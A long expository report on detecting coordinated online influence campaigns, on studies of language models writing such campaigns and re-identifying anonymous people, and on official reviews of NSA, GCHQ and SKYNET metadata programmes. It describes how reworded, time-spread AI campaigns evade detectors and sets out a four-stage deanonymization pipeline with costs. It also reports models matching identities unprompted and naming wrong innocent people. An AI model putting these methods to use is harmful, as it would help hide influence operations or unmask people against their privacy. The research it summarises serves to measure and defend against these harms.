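Ordinary people also coordinate. Fans agree on a time to promote a singer's hashtag, and protesters send each other links to share. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, gives activists, social movements and mutual support groups as standard examples of authentic coordination. It treats authenticity and harm as separate questions, since people can harass someone under their real names, and a network of fake accounts can be harmless.

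Detectors are much better at finding coordination than at classifying it. Researchers have had only limited success in telling authentic from inauthentic coordination, or harmless from harmful, according to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025). In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020), the classifier's precision dropped sharply when it had to distinguish state campaigns from legitimate communities that also coordinate. Some of the false positives came on days when people were reacting to real events.

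*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that coordinated accounts in political disputes often post in bursts during critical events. A detector that ignored the days of those events would miss much of the coordinated activity.

The choice of innocent accounts strongly affects a test's result. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that using randomly chosen users inflates the scores of bot detectors, and recommends testing them on people who post as often as bots but are not coordinating. It also recommends training on an old election and testing on current posts, because campaigns change their habits. For a tool that governments might use, organised protesters would be an equally important comparison group, since they are the people it would most easily mistake for a covert campaign.

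Correctly identifying a cluster of accounts as a covert campaign does not identify its sponsor. A public relations firm could run the same fake accounts for a ministry one month and a mining company the next, and the pattern of shared posts might not change. The subject of the posts is a clue, but several governments may have the same enemies, and a sponsor can make its campaign look like someone else's.

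Twitter sometimes attributed a set of accounts to more than one government, despite having data that outsiders lack. In March 2020 it attributed 5,350 accounts to Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia together. Wang and colleagues left this set out because they could not assign it to a single country. They also merged the accounts Twitter had linked to Egypt with those it had linked to the Emirates, because Twitter's documentation described an operation managed from both countries.

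A detector that scores well on these archives has found accounts that Twitter grouped together. The score doesn't show who paid for the accounts, and the attribution to a particular government still depends on Twitter's investigation. To confirm a sponsor independently, an investigator would need evidence such as contracts, payments, login records or testimony.

### Campaigns written by AI

Most of these detectors were built when writing thousands of different messages was expensive. In a Telegram study, Antonakaki and Ioannidis had a language model write campaigns and planted them among real messages from up to 195 public channels covering the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025. Each campaign had five, ten or 20 invented channels, which published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and up to four that promoted a fictional story. Because the researchers had planted the campaigns, they knew every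 member.

| What the detector looks for | Easy campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Same text everywhere | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting at the same time | Within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One a day, with vague claims | 0.87–0.94 |

A detector that looked for shared links worked perfectly when the posts contained them but was useless when they did not. An operator can use a language model to reword posts, spread them out and remove the links with almost no effort. A detector that compared the posts' meanings still worked after all of these changes, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

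That detector needs the content of the posts. Of the five, only the detector that looked for simultaneous posting relied purely on metadata, and a six-hour spread made it no better than guessing. The researchers did not test the method based on similar gaps, which does not require accounts to act together.

The meaning detector was of little practical use against a quieter campaign. With one vague campaign post a day, its AUC was still at least 0.87, but an analyst who checked the ten channels it ranked most suspicious would have found at most one of the ten planted ones. To catch eight of the ten when each channel wrote in its own voice, the detector also had to wrongly flag 16.6% of the 195 real channels, or about 32, for a precision of 20%.

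The detector falsely accused channels in some political communities more often than in others. It flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. During the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, a different detector, which compared wording, flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. The Israeli percentages are rough because there were only eight Israeli channels. Still, the choice of detector could determine which political community is suspected. Channels that relay the same news agencies or echo each other are the most likely to be falsely accused.

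Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns in a simulated Telegram, where the language model wrote the ordinary channels' posts too. Every detector failed there, and the one that compared meanings had an AUC of about 0.6. The simulated channels were so alike that their typical coordination score was about 40 times that of real channels. Posts on real platforms could also become more alike as more people write with AI, though Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not measure whether they have.

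The simulation allowed a direct test of influence because the researchers controlled which channels saw which posts. In runs where some ordinary channels received the campaign's posts, between 10 and 15 of them restated its claims, compared with none in runs where no ordinary channel received the posts. This is much better evidence of influence than matching behaviour, although the influenced channels were software. The detector then wrongly flagged many of the persuaded channels as part of the campaign. On a real platform, a detector could likewise mistake people who come to believe a covert campaign's message for its agents.

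AI agents can also coordinate without being told how. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated network of 50 agents, ten of which had the goal of promoting a political candidate and a hashtag. In one version the ten did not know who their teammates were, in another they did, and in a third they also discussed and voted on strategy. They coordinated nearly as much when they only knew their teammates as when they also held discussions. The agents formed denser networks, wrote more similar posts and reshared the same content, which are the signals that standard detectors look for. Nobody had told them to avoid detection, so a careless AI campaign might be easier to catch than the planted Telegram ones.

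These results come from planted or simulated campaigns. AI swarms are groups of agents that adapt and pursue a goal with some independence. Their components are emerging, but *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) says fully autonomous swarms "are not yet proven to be widely deployed". It distinguishes these swarms from campaigns in which people use AI to run many accounts.

A test on a real swarm would need data that outsiders seldom have. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues explain in *IO Factory* (2026) that each account in such a campaign can look ordinary, with its own voice and schedule, so the evidence is in patterns across accounts, platforms and time. Platforms restrict access to their data, and each has data only from its own service.

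## Tests of what language models add

In the Telegram study a language model wrote the propaganda, and language models can also do some of the analyst's work. Older software joined two datasets by finding identifiers that appeared in both, such as a name or a phone number. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, which examines the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies, gives the example of FALCON-SA, a Palantir tool that US immigration officers used to link government and commercial records. Analysts first had to sort the information into categories. A language model can extract facts from unsorted reports, transcripts and posts. An analyst can also ask it an open question about everyone in the data, such as who is likely to organise a protest, though the answer may be wrong.

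Models can also join records that share no identifier. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, used a program that finds the entries most similar in meaning and spelling, then picks the most likely match. It equalled or beat most earlier methods without any training for the task. Dasanaike also found that language models could guess American voters' ethnicity from their names with up to 83.8% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for a standard method. In other countries, they could infer religion and caste. A government could therefore search a list of names for members of a minority, even if nobody had recorded who belonged to it.

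The biggest change may be in labour. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, former CIA officer Mulligan (2026) argues that security services never had enough people to find the few signs of spying in a mass of innocuous data, and that AI can now search it automatically. But Mulligan also says that no surveillance system can tell which of the many people who drop paper cups in the street, if any, is a spy leaving a message. A security service can investigate every cup that a suspected spy drops, so it still benefits greatly from having a seed, meaning a suspect to start from.

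### Matching accounts to people

The most detailed test of re-identification by language models comes from ETH Zurich, the AI company Anthropic and the research programme MATS. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts and hid these among about 89,000 others. The software then had to find the account that belonged to each profile, in four stages:

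1. **Extract.** A language model summarised each account's posts as a short biography.
2. **Search.** Another model turned each biography into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software kept the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. **Reason.** A cheap model chose the best of the 100 or none of them, and a stronger one checked the chosen pair.
4. **Calibrate.** The stronger model gave a confidence score, and the researchers accepted only matches above a threshold.

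Recall here is the share of the 987 profiles that the software matched correctly.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, adapted from film ratings | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At the stricter setting, the full method found about 445 of the 987 accounts and made four or five wrong matches. The older method is a weak comparison because it used only a list of 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as employers and programming languages. Most of the improvement at high precision came from the reasoning stage.

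Recall at 90% precision fell slowly as the candidate pool grew, from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to 27% with 100 million candidates, but that pool is more than a thousand times the size of the largest they tested.

In these tests every profile had a matching account. A real investigator often won't know whether the person has an account, so the base rate becomes a problem again. The researchers studied this by splitting Reddit users' comment histories in two, with a year's gap between the parts. They estimated that even if only one history in 10,000 had a match, the software could find 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

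The test was too small to support that estimate. To reach 90% precision, the software would have to wrongly match only about one in a million of the histories that had no match, but the researchers tested only 5,000 such histories. A single wrong match would have ruled out 90% precision, so the estimate must come from a threshold at which the software made none. With no errors in 5,000, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.06%, which would put precision between 1% and 2%.

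In the paper's simpler version, an agent (a language model that can use tools on its own) searched the open web to find each person's name, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. Among 338 Hacker News users, it named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly. These users had linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they were not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues accept that recall would probably be lower for people who are. They expect precision to fall less, because a good method should decline to guess when there are few clues.

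### Redacted interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published research. Li then had an agent search for the publications, and it found the right ones for six interviews. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have a single author and so identified the interviewee. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to publication and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

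Lermen and colleagues later tested their agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged that it had named nine people correctly and two wrongly. Across all 1,250 interviews, the success rate was much lower because most people did not describe a published project. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports 43 matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53, including some that only narrowed the interviewee down to a small group.

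None of these researchers had a list of the true names, so Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on the public web pages of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They tested 15 combinations of models and settings, and the best five named 47% to 48% of the people. Three models named 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. All 822 people had a public web presence, so the rates would be lower for the general population.

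### Location traces and film ratings

The tests so far have started from text and relied on clues such as a job, a hobby or a research topic, which call detail records don't contain.

In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) started from metadata instead. They gave agents three weeks of simulated location points for each of 43 consenting people in Switzerland, clustered around the person's real home and workplace. The agents worked out which cluster was the home, looked up the address, checked a register to see how many dwellings the building had, and searched directories and company websites for a name. They named 19 people, 18 of them correctly. The researchers' own searches had found that only 25 of the 43 were identifiable. Each attempt cost an average of $2.24 and took 17 minutes.

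The agents got the names by matching metadata to public text. Nineteen participants appeared in a public residential register, and those listed were easier to identify, so the method might do worse in a country without such a register. Real location data can be noisier than the simulated data, but it also shows more of the places a person visits.

Suppose an agency held such traces for the 25,000 people within two hops of a suspect. At the same rates, running the agents on all of them would cost about $56,000 and produce roughly 10,500 correct names and 600 wrong ones. The estimate of 600 is very uncertain because it is based on one error. Most of the correct names would belong to people with no connection to the suspect's group.

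In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran a test that involved no text or web access. They gave agents the film ratings and rating dates of 1,000 Netflix users, then asked them to identify one user from a few of that user's ratings, with the scores and dates altered. With two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right user 79% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 4.5 and 56% to 60% for a 2008 algorithm designed for this task. With eight ratings, all three were right at least 97% of the time. So the better model helped most when there was little data, and the older algorithm did nearly as well when there was more.

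The same researchers made pairs of ten-row tables of times and places, with exactly one person in both tables. When they asked the models for the match, GPT-5 found it in 90% of cases and Claude 4.5 in 85%. When they asked a routine question that did not mention identification, Claude 4.5 still matched the person in 70% of cases and GPT-5 in 25%. An analyst could therefore identify someone without meaning to. Text did not guarantee success, since an agent with web access identified only one person from 30 redacted ChatGPT conversations.

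These are tests of identity. No published test appears to have given a language model only call records or email headers and asked it to find a hidden group. Boudourides compared several methods on email and covert networks but did not include a language model.

A language model that reads the text of emails, not just the metadata, can discover what kind of relationship two people have. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes a test in which a model received all the emails each Enron employee had sent or received and had to describe everyone that employee was emailing. It correctly identified one employee who was having an affair with a colleague. The headers alone would have shown only that the two wrote to each other. Because this is a single example, it doesn't show how often such inferences are wrong.

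### Language models on network maps

Language models are bad at reading large networks. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 202 tasks, such as finding shortest paths, on networks of different sizes. In one version the model read the list of ties as text, and in another it wrote a program that loaded the network from a file. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

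| Nodes in the network | Model reads the ties as text | Model writes a program |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 78% |
| 100 | 39% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 46% |

The programs failed on the largest networks mainly because they ran out of time or memory. Many of the models were small or old, so today's best would score higher. But the largest network in the test was smaller than the network within two hops of one phone. *GraphWalk* (2026) also found that models produced fewer false positives when they had tools for following ties.

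Stronger models also had difficulty splitting a network into communities. *GraphInfer-Bench* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sorting small networks of papers, patents or products into groups, with the items' titles provided. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true groups, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.31, GPT-5 scored 0.26, and a small graph neural network scored 0.46. The neural network had the advantage of training on similar examples, unlike the language models. Newer models may have closed the gap. Claude was better than the neural network at spotting the one item that did not belong, with 64% correct against 41%.

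With metadata alone, a language model probably helps mainly by running the older tools. Someone who cannot program could ask it for a two-hop map and a list of the people with the highest betweenness. That list would be no better evidence of who leads the group than an expert's ranking made with the same tools.

### Wrong names and invented links

A model's stated confidence can help predict whether its answer is right. For the six strongest setups with web search in Wen and Li's tests, keeping only the answers marked "high" or "very high" raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. But the accuracy of answers with the same confidence label varied with the model and its access to web search. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when its confidence was "very high" but only 44% of the time when it was "high". DeepSeek-V4 Flash was right 99% of the time at "very high" with web search but 55%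 without it. An agency would therefore need to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model or its sources.

Wrong answers can also point to real people. When the correct person appeared in the search results but the model chose someone else, it named a specific person who had nothing to do with the interview in 82% of cases.

Models that turn documents into network maps can also invent ties. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports a check of 6,014 relationships that a model had extracted during web research. Of these, 2.4% were faulty, including 0.65% with no basis in the source and 0.27% with a distorted meaning or direction. That rate is low for a research summary, but at the same rate a map with a million ties would contain about 6,500 invented ties, enough to connect many innocent people to a small covert group. Getting the direction wrong is also a serious mistake in a study of influence,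 and in one of the paper's examples the model reversed cause and effect.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Human review protects people only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Checking a tie in a network map usually takes effort, because someone has to find the original call or message.

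Professionals may be less likely to follow wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on an easy question, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 60% lower. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) likewise found that automation bias was weak or absent when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs.

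Those results are encouraging, but Just Security points out that analysts may fear blame for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one. No one appears to have tested investigators on a network map that contained planted errors.

### Could models reduce error?

The same abilities could protect innocent people. A model could look for an ordinary reason for each suspicious contact, such as a shared employer or a delivery company's number. It could also cite the call or document behind every tie, so that a reviewer could check it much more quickly.

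In tests by Lermen and colleagues, the reasoning stage improved results greatly, which suggests that re-examining the evidence can separate true matches from false ones. The Swiss location study included checks to stop the search when the evidence was weak. In 14 of the 16 cases where no identification was possible, the agents stopped without naming anyone.

Models sometimes mishandle contrary evidence, though. When Wen and Li replaced some true details in the interviews with false ones, average accuracy fell from 75% to 34%. Several models flagged the contradictions but labeled them transcription errors and kept their original candidate. A model that has already picked out a suspect could discount an alibi in the same way.

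Citations are easier to test. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) used software to check whether the passage cited for each relationship appeared in the source, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely cited a passage that did not. For *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026), people checked 64 relationships by hand against their cited passages. However, *FIRME* (2026), which describes a system for investment research, warns that software can verify a quotation and still attach the relationship to the wrong entity. A police file could likewise quote a source accurately but attach the relationship to a different person with the same name.

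Nobody appears to have measured whether either safeguard reduces false accusations in a search for a covert network. In a good test, researchers would give investigators the records of a known group and of its members' relatives and colleagues. Only some of the investigators would have a model that looked for innocent explanations and cited its sources. The researchers would then count how many uninvolved people the investigators accused with and without the model.

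## Official reviews and leaked documents on intelligence programmes

Intelligence agencies have tried these methods on far more data than any university researcher has, and they sometimes learn who the suspects really were, but they publish almost none of their data or findings. Outsiders rely on official reviews and leaked documents. Reviewers read secret files but can publish only part of what they find. Leaks tend to show how a system was designed and seldom include what happened to the people it flagged.

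### The bulk phone-record programme

The NSA began collecting Americans' call detail records in bulk after the September 11, 2001, attacks, at first on the president's authority and from May 2006 under orders of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The agency kept the records for five years, so it often already had records of a suspect's calls when it first heard of the suspect. Every search had to begin with an approved seed, and the NSA said it did not search the records for suspicious patterns.

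The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2014 report explains that in 2012 the court approved software that followed every approved seed out to three hops and copied the results into a separate database, the "corporate store". This weakened the seed rule, because analysts could search that database for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, even using phone numbers that were not under suspicion.

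Officials wanted the whole country's records partly because a request to a phone company could take days and companies had to keep records for only 18 months. Complete records also gave analysts immediate access to the second hop, the contacts of a suspect's contacts. In one of the board's hypothetical cases, a suspect often calls three numbers, D, E and F. The full records of those numbers show that E and F also call each other, always around the time one of them has been in touch with the suspect. Investigators would look at E and F first, which they would have had no reason to do from the suspect's records alone.

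To find out whether these advantages had ever mattered, the board examined 12 terrorism cases in which the intelligence agencies said the phone records had contributed to a success.

| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Gave the FBI quick leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
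| Helped identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Uncovered a plot | 0 |
| Disrupted a plot | 0 |

(Some cases count more than once.)

The details in the first row mostly repeated what the FBI had found by other means. In September 2009, for instance, the NSA intercepted emails in which someone in the United States asked an al-Qaeda courier about mixing explosives. The FBI traced the emails to Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway, and followed him from Colorado to New York. The bulk phone records contributed only one concrete detail, a previously unknown phone number belonging to Adis Medunjanin, an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

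The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between Moalin's phone and a number in Somalia that it associated with the militant group al-Shabaab. The FBI had investigated Moalin years earlier and closed the case, which it then reopened. A jury convicted Moalin and three others in 2013 of sending money to al-Shabaab. The board thought the FBI might well have noticed the number anyway, because it was already linked to other open investigations.

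Officials had publicly given the programme more credit in this case. The FBI's deputy director, Sean Joyce, told Congress that without it the bureau "would not have been able to reopen" the case, according to Hiiraan Online. In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), Ninth Circuit appeals judges who had read the classified files ruled that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. They added that any contrary impression created by officials' statements was "inconsistent with the contents of the classified record". How much the NSA's tip mattered is still secret.

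Supporters of the programme also argued that it could have prevented the September 11 attacks. In early 2000 the NSA listened to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man named Khalid, without knowing that he was the future hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar or that he was calling from San Diego. The board replied that the government knew the safe house's number and could have asked phone companies who was calling it. The CIA also knew that al-Mihdhar had an American visa but did not tell the FBI. The agencies needed to share information with each other, and a bigger database would not have made them do so.

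The board concluded that the programme had "shown minimal value" against terrorism and had no adequate legal basis. Its five members split three to two on these conclusions, according to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. Some officials had compared the programme to fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house never burns down. The board answered that the programme had given no warning of the subway plot or of two other attempted bombings.

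Since the agencies themselves put forward the 12 cases, these cases are strong evidence that the bulk records added little to what the FBI could already do. They are weaker evidence about contact chaining, because the FBI could do some chaining without the NSA. At least one phone company had been able to search a suspect's contacts' contacts for the FBI. The five cases in the second row also suggest that complete records have a modest advantage, since finding no American contacts means much less if some calls are missing.

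### The smaller successor

The two-hop system that replaced bulk collection in 2015 cost about $100 million over four years and led to 15 intelligence reports. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2020 review, only two of them gave the FBI information it did not already have. After receiving one, the bureau vetted someone and decided to take no further action. The other contained new information about a phone number already known to the authorities and led to a foreign intelligence investigation (Setzer 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*).

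The NSA had only 11 targets in 2018, but it collected 434 million records that year, or nearly 40 million per target. It had no right to receive some of them. Phone companies had sent inaccurate data about targets' contacts, and the agency used that data to request records for the second hop, which brought in strangers' calls. The NSA could not reliably separate these records from the ones it was allowed to have, so in 2018 it began deleting everything it had collected under the programme since 2015. It suspended the programme in early 2019.

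The board's report attributes the poor results partly to terrorists' increasing use of chat apps and encrypted messages, which a search of ordinary phone records was likely to miss. But the report also gives a legal reason for the second hop, which is that without it, investigators may not have enough evidence against a go-between to obtain the records that would reveal the link.

### The British review

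British intelligence agencies also obtain communications data in bulk from phone and internet companies under a power known as bulk acquisition. In 2016, while Parliament was debating a new surveillance law, the government asked its independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, David Anderson, to examine this and three other bulk powers. *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (Anderson, 2016) found "a proven operational case" for bulk acquisition.

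Anderson's security-cleared team studied about 60 cases from MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, along with the intelligence reports behind them. It also read internal agency documents on how useful the powers were, and interviewed about 85 officials, partly about whether other methods would have worked. Anderson judged bulk acquisition crucial against terrorism, espionage and the spread of weapons, and said requests for particular people's data could not match it.

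One reason is that a bulk database lets an agency search every company's records at once. Suppose an informant says that an unknown courier was in one town on Monday and another on Friday. A search of everyone's records might produce a short list of phones that were in both places, but the agency needs a name or number before it can request one person's records. Where alternatives to the bulk powers existed, Anderson found them "often less effective, more dangerous, more resource-intensive, more intrusive or slower".

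One case in the review was a kidnapping in Afghanistan. Anderson thought it highly likely that, without bulk interception, one or more of the hostages would have died before a rescue attempt. Bulk interception can collect the content of messages, so the case is only indirect evidence for the value of metadata.

The agencies selected the case studies and had every incentive to pick their best. A collection of successes cannot show how often a search led to the wrong person. The team also worked fast. Liberty (2016), a civil liberties group that had campaigned over the bill, notes that Anderson delivered his final report two months after the government published the terms of reference. Unlike critics outside government, however, he had access to internal documents and could question the officials who used the data.

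### Why the two countries' reviews differ

The American programmes were restricted to counterterrorism, and the board gave most weight to threats to the United States. British agencies also used bulk powers against foreign spies, cyberattacks, organised crime and child sexual abuse, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Bulk Powers Review* (2016). This gave them many more investigations in which the data might help. The American records also excluded phone locations, which British communications data can include.

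Anderson pointed out, in a passage reproduced by GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight, that the agencies also used the data very differently. The NSA searched its bulk records with around 300 seed numbers a year, while MI5 made 20,042 applications in 2015. MI5 evidently treated bulk data as an everyday tool. In the United States, the FBI did much of its everyday checking with national security letters, which let it demand records from a company without a judge's approval, so the NSA's copy of the same records was often redundant. This probably explains a good part of the disagreement, since a phone record can be valuable to an investigator even if bulk collection adds little to the other ways of getting it.

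The reviewers also applied different tests. The American board asked whether any unique benefit outweighed the loss of privacy. Anderson considered whether other methods could have achieved the same results, but his terms of reference left Parliament to decide whether the powers were proportionate. A reader could accept both reviews and conclude that bulk phone data is sometimes useful, but that a country with good alternatives should not collect it.

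Neither review establishes how accurate the inferences were. Measuring accuracy would require knowing how many people the searches brought under suspicion and how many of them turned out to be involved. A count of successful cases does not provide this information.

### SKYNET

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, contain some error rates. The June 2012 slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) describe an attempt to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders among the users of about 55 million phones in Pakistan. The NSA looked for "different people using phones in similar ways" rather than tracing contacts outwards from known couriers.

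The software described each phone with 80 features. For example, known couriers travelled more than typical users, so their phones connected to more masts. According to The Intercept (2015), a second presentation lists other signs, such as receiving calls but never making them, changing SIM cards or handsets often, and making overnight trips. Analysts could also ask who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month, and whom each traveller called on arrival.

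The NSA had only seven known couriers to learn from. Its first detector averaged their features and looked for phones with features close to that average. It then tried a random forest, which trains many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their predictions. Finally, it added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns.

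| Method | Other phones wrongly flagged when half the couriers are caught | Top 500 phones already under surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 0.64 (expected) |
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% at best | Not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 5 |
| Random forest, extra examples | 0.008% | 21 |

Across 55 million phones, the last two error rates would mean about 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms. The rates are also much less certain than they appear. The NSA measured them on 100,000 randomly chosen phones, so a rate of 0.008% represents about eight people. Catching "half" of seven couriers means catching three or four. If it was four, the true recall could be from about 18% to 90%.

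The extra training examples may have made the detector partly circular, because analysts chose them for their travel patterns and the software then learned to find phones with such patterns. The results also got slightly worse on another measure, which is based on how close to the top of the list a known courier ranks.

The NSA was encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were under surveillance, about 33 times as many as guessing would produce. This shows that the scores were related to something analysts cared about. But surveillance of a phone doesn't prove that its user was a courier, and the slides give no such check on the other 479 phones.

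### A journalist on the list

Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the NSA thought the highest-scoring one was probably used by Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide lists Zaidan as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

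Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received his taped messages, so his contacts and travel were unusual. Documents from bin Laden's compound suggest that al-Qaeda saw him as a journalist. In 2010, when Zaidan was planning a documentary, bin Laden told his deputies to collect Zaidan's questions and added that he did not want him to interview any of his own family. The software may have been right about how Zaidan used his phone, but a reporter who covers al-Qaeda and a courier who works for it can leave similar records despite their different purposes.

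The accusation against Zaidan may not have started with the software. The slide gives him a number from the government's terrorism watch list, which suggests that officials had a file on him before SKYNET scored his phone. If so, the score could have made an existing mistake look like a confirmed finding. The NSA declined to explain the listing.

### Patrick Ball's criticism

Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's assessment "ridiculously optimistic" in Grothoff and Porup's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016). His simplest objection was that seven known couriers were too few to train or test a model. He added that the software would miss any terrorist who behaved differently from those seven, an error the agency could not detect by testing on the same people.

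Ball also said the test would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records for training and testing. According to the slides, the agency avoided this with the couriers by holding out each one in turn, training the software on the other six and then trying to find the one held out. The slides are less clear about whether it kept the 100,000 ordinary phones used for testing separate from those used for training.

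Holding out one courier does not solve the problem if all seven came from the same group. If they shared contacts, routes and habits, training on six could make the seventh easy to find, while a courier in another city would be much harder to find. Grothoff and Porup describe a related problem with the comparison group. A random sample of 100,000 people leaves out most of the ties between ordinary users, while the couriers remain a tight cluster. This may have affected the results, depending on whether the NSA calculated each person's contacts from the sample or from the full records, which the slides do not make clear.

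Ball criticised the work more mildly in SC Magazine, saying that random forests were a good method but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. His criticism seems fair, given the evidence in the slides. The NSA itself described the findings as preliminary and wrote that "much remains".

### What happened to the people SKYNET flagged

Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in May 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". According to MTV Lebanon's *Guns Don't Kill People, Algorithms Do that Now*, he then assured the audience that the government did not do this to American citizens. The remark shows that metadata contributed to decisions to kill, but not whether SKYNET's scores did or how much other evidence the decisions required.

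The title of Grothoff and Porup's article goes further than the leaked slides can support. They estimate 99,000 false alarms, about 25 times their highest estimate of 4,000 for everyone killed by American drones in Pakistan since 2004. The United States therefore cannot have been killing everyone above the software's threshold for flagging people. Their lower estimate of 15,000 people applies the 0.008% false-alarm rate to Pakistan's whole population, although the NSA scored only 55 million phones. They also acknowledge that they don't know whether analysts reviewed the people the software flagged.

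Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt* considers it much more likely that metadata analysis was one of several sources available to analysts and commanders. Serious harm could still result if people gave a score too much weight. Under the laws of war, whether someone is a lawful target depends largely on what that person does, and the article warns that metadata could in practice replace this test with one based on the person's associations.

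Metadata's clearest success in Pakistan came from a much narrower search. According to The Intercept, the CIA used phone-calling patterns to track one al-Qaeda courier, who led it to bin Laden's house. The agency had a particular person to follow, so it did not have to pick a courier out of 55 million phones.

Zaidan sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, alleging in *Zaidan v. Trump* that his SKYNET score had put him on a list of people the United States might kill. The judge dismissed his claims in 2018 because he had not shown enough to have standing, according to Midpage. The judge let Zaidan's co-plaintiff, the American journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem, continue after he described five near misses from airstrikes in Syria. Ahl reports in *D.C. District Court Dismisses Journalist’s Drone Lawsuit* that the judge later dismissed that case too, because the evidence it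 needed was a state secret. Neither ruling decided whether the government had used SKYNET to choose targets.

### Lavender

The evidence about Israel's Lavender system is mainly testimony. *‘Lavender’*, which +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published in April 2024, quotes anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said the system was designed to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets.

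Lavender reportedly learned from data on known militants and gave other people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Suspicious features included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses, according to Fortune (2024), which could not independently verify the report. These features resemble SKYNET's, and they have innocent explanations in a war, when people lose their phones and flee their homes. Lavender reportedly also used photos and other intelligence, so its results are not a test of metadata alone.

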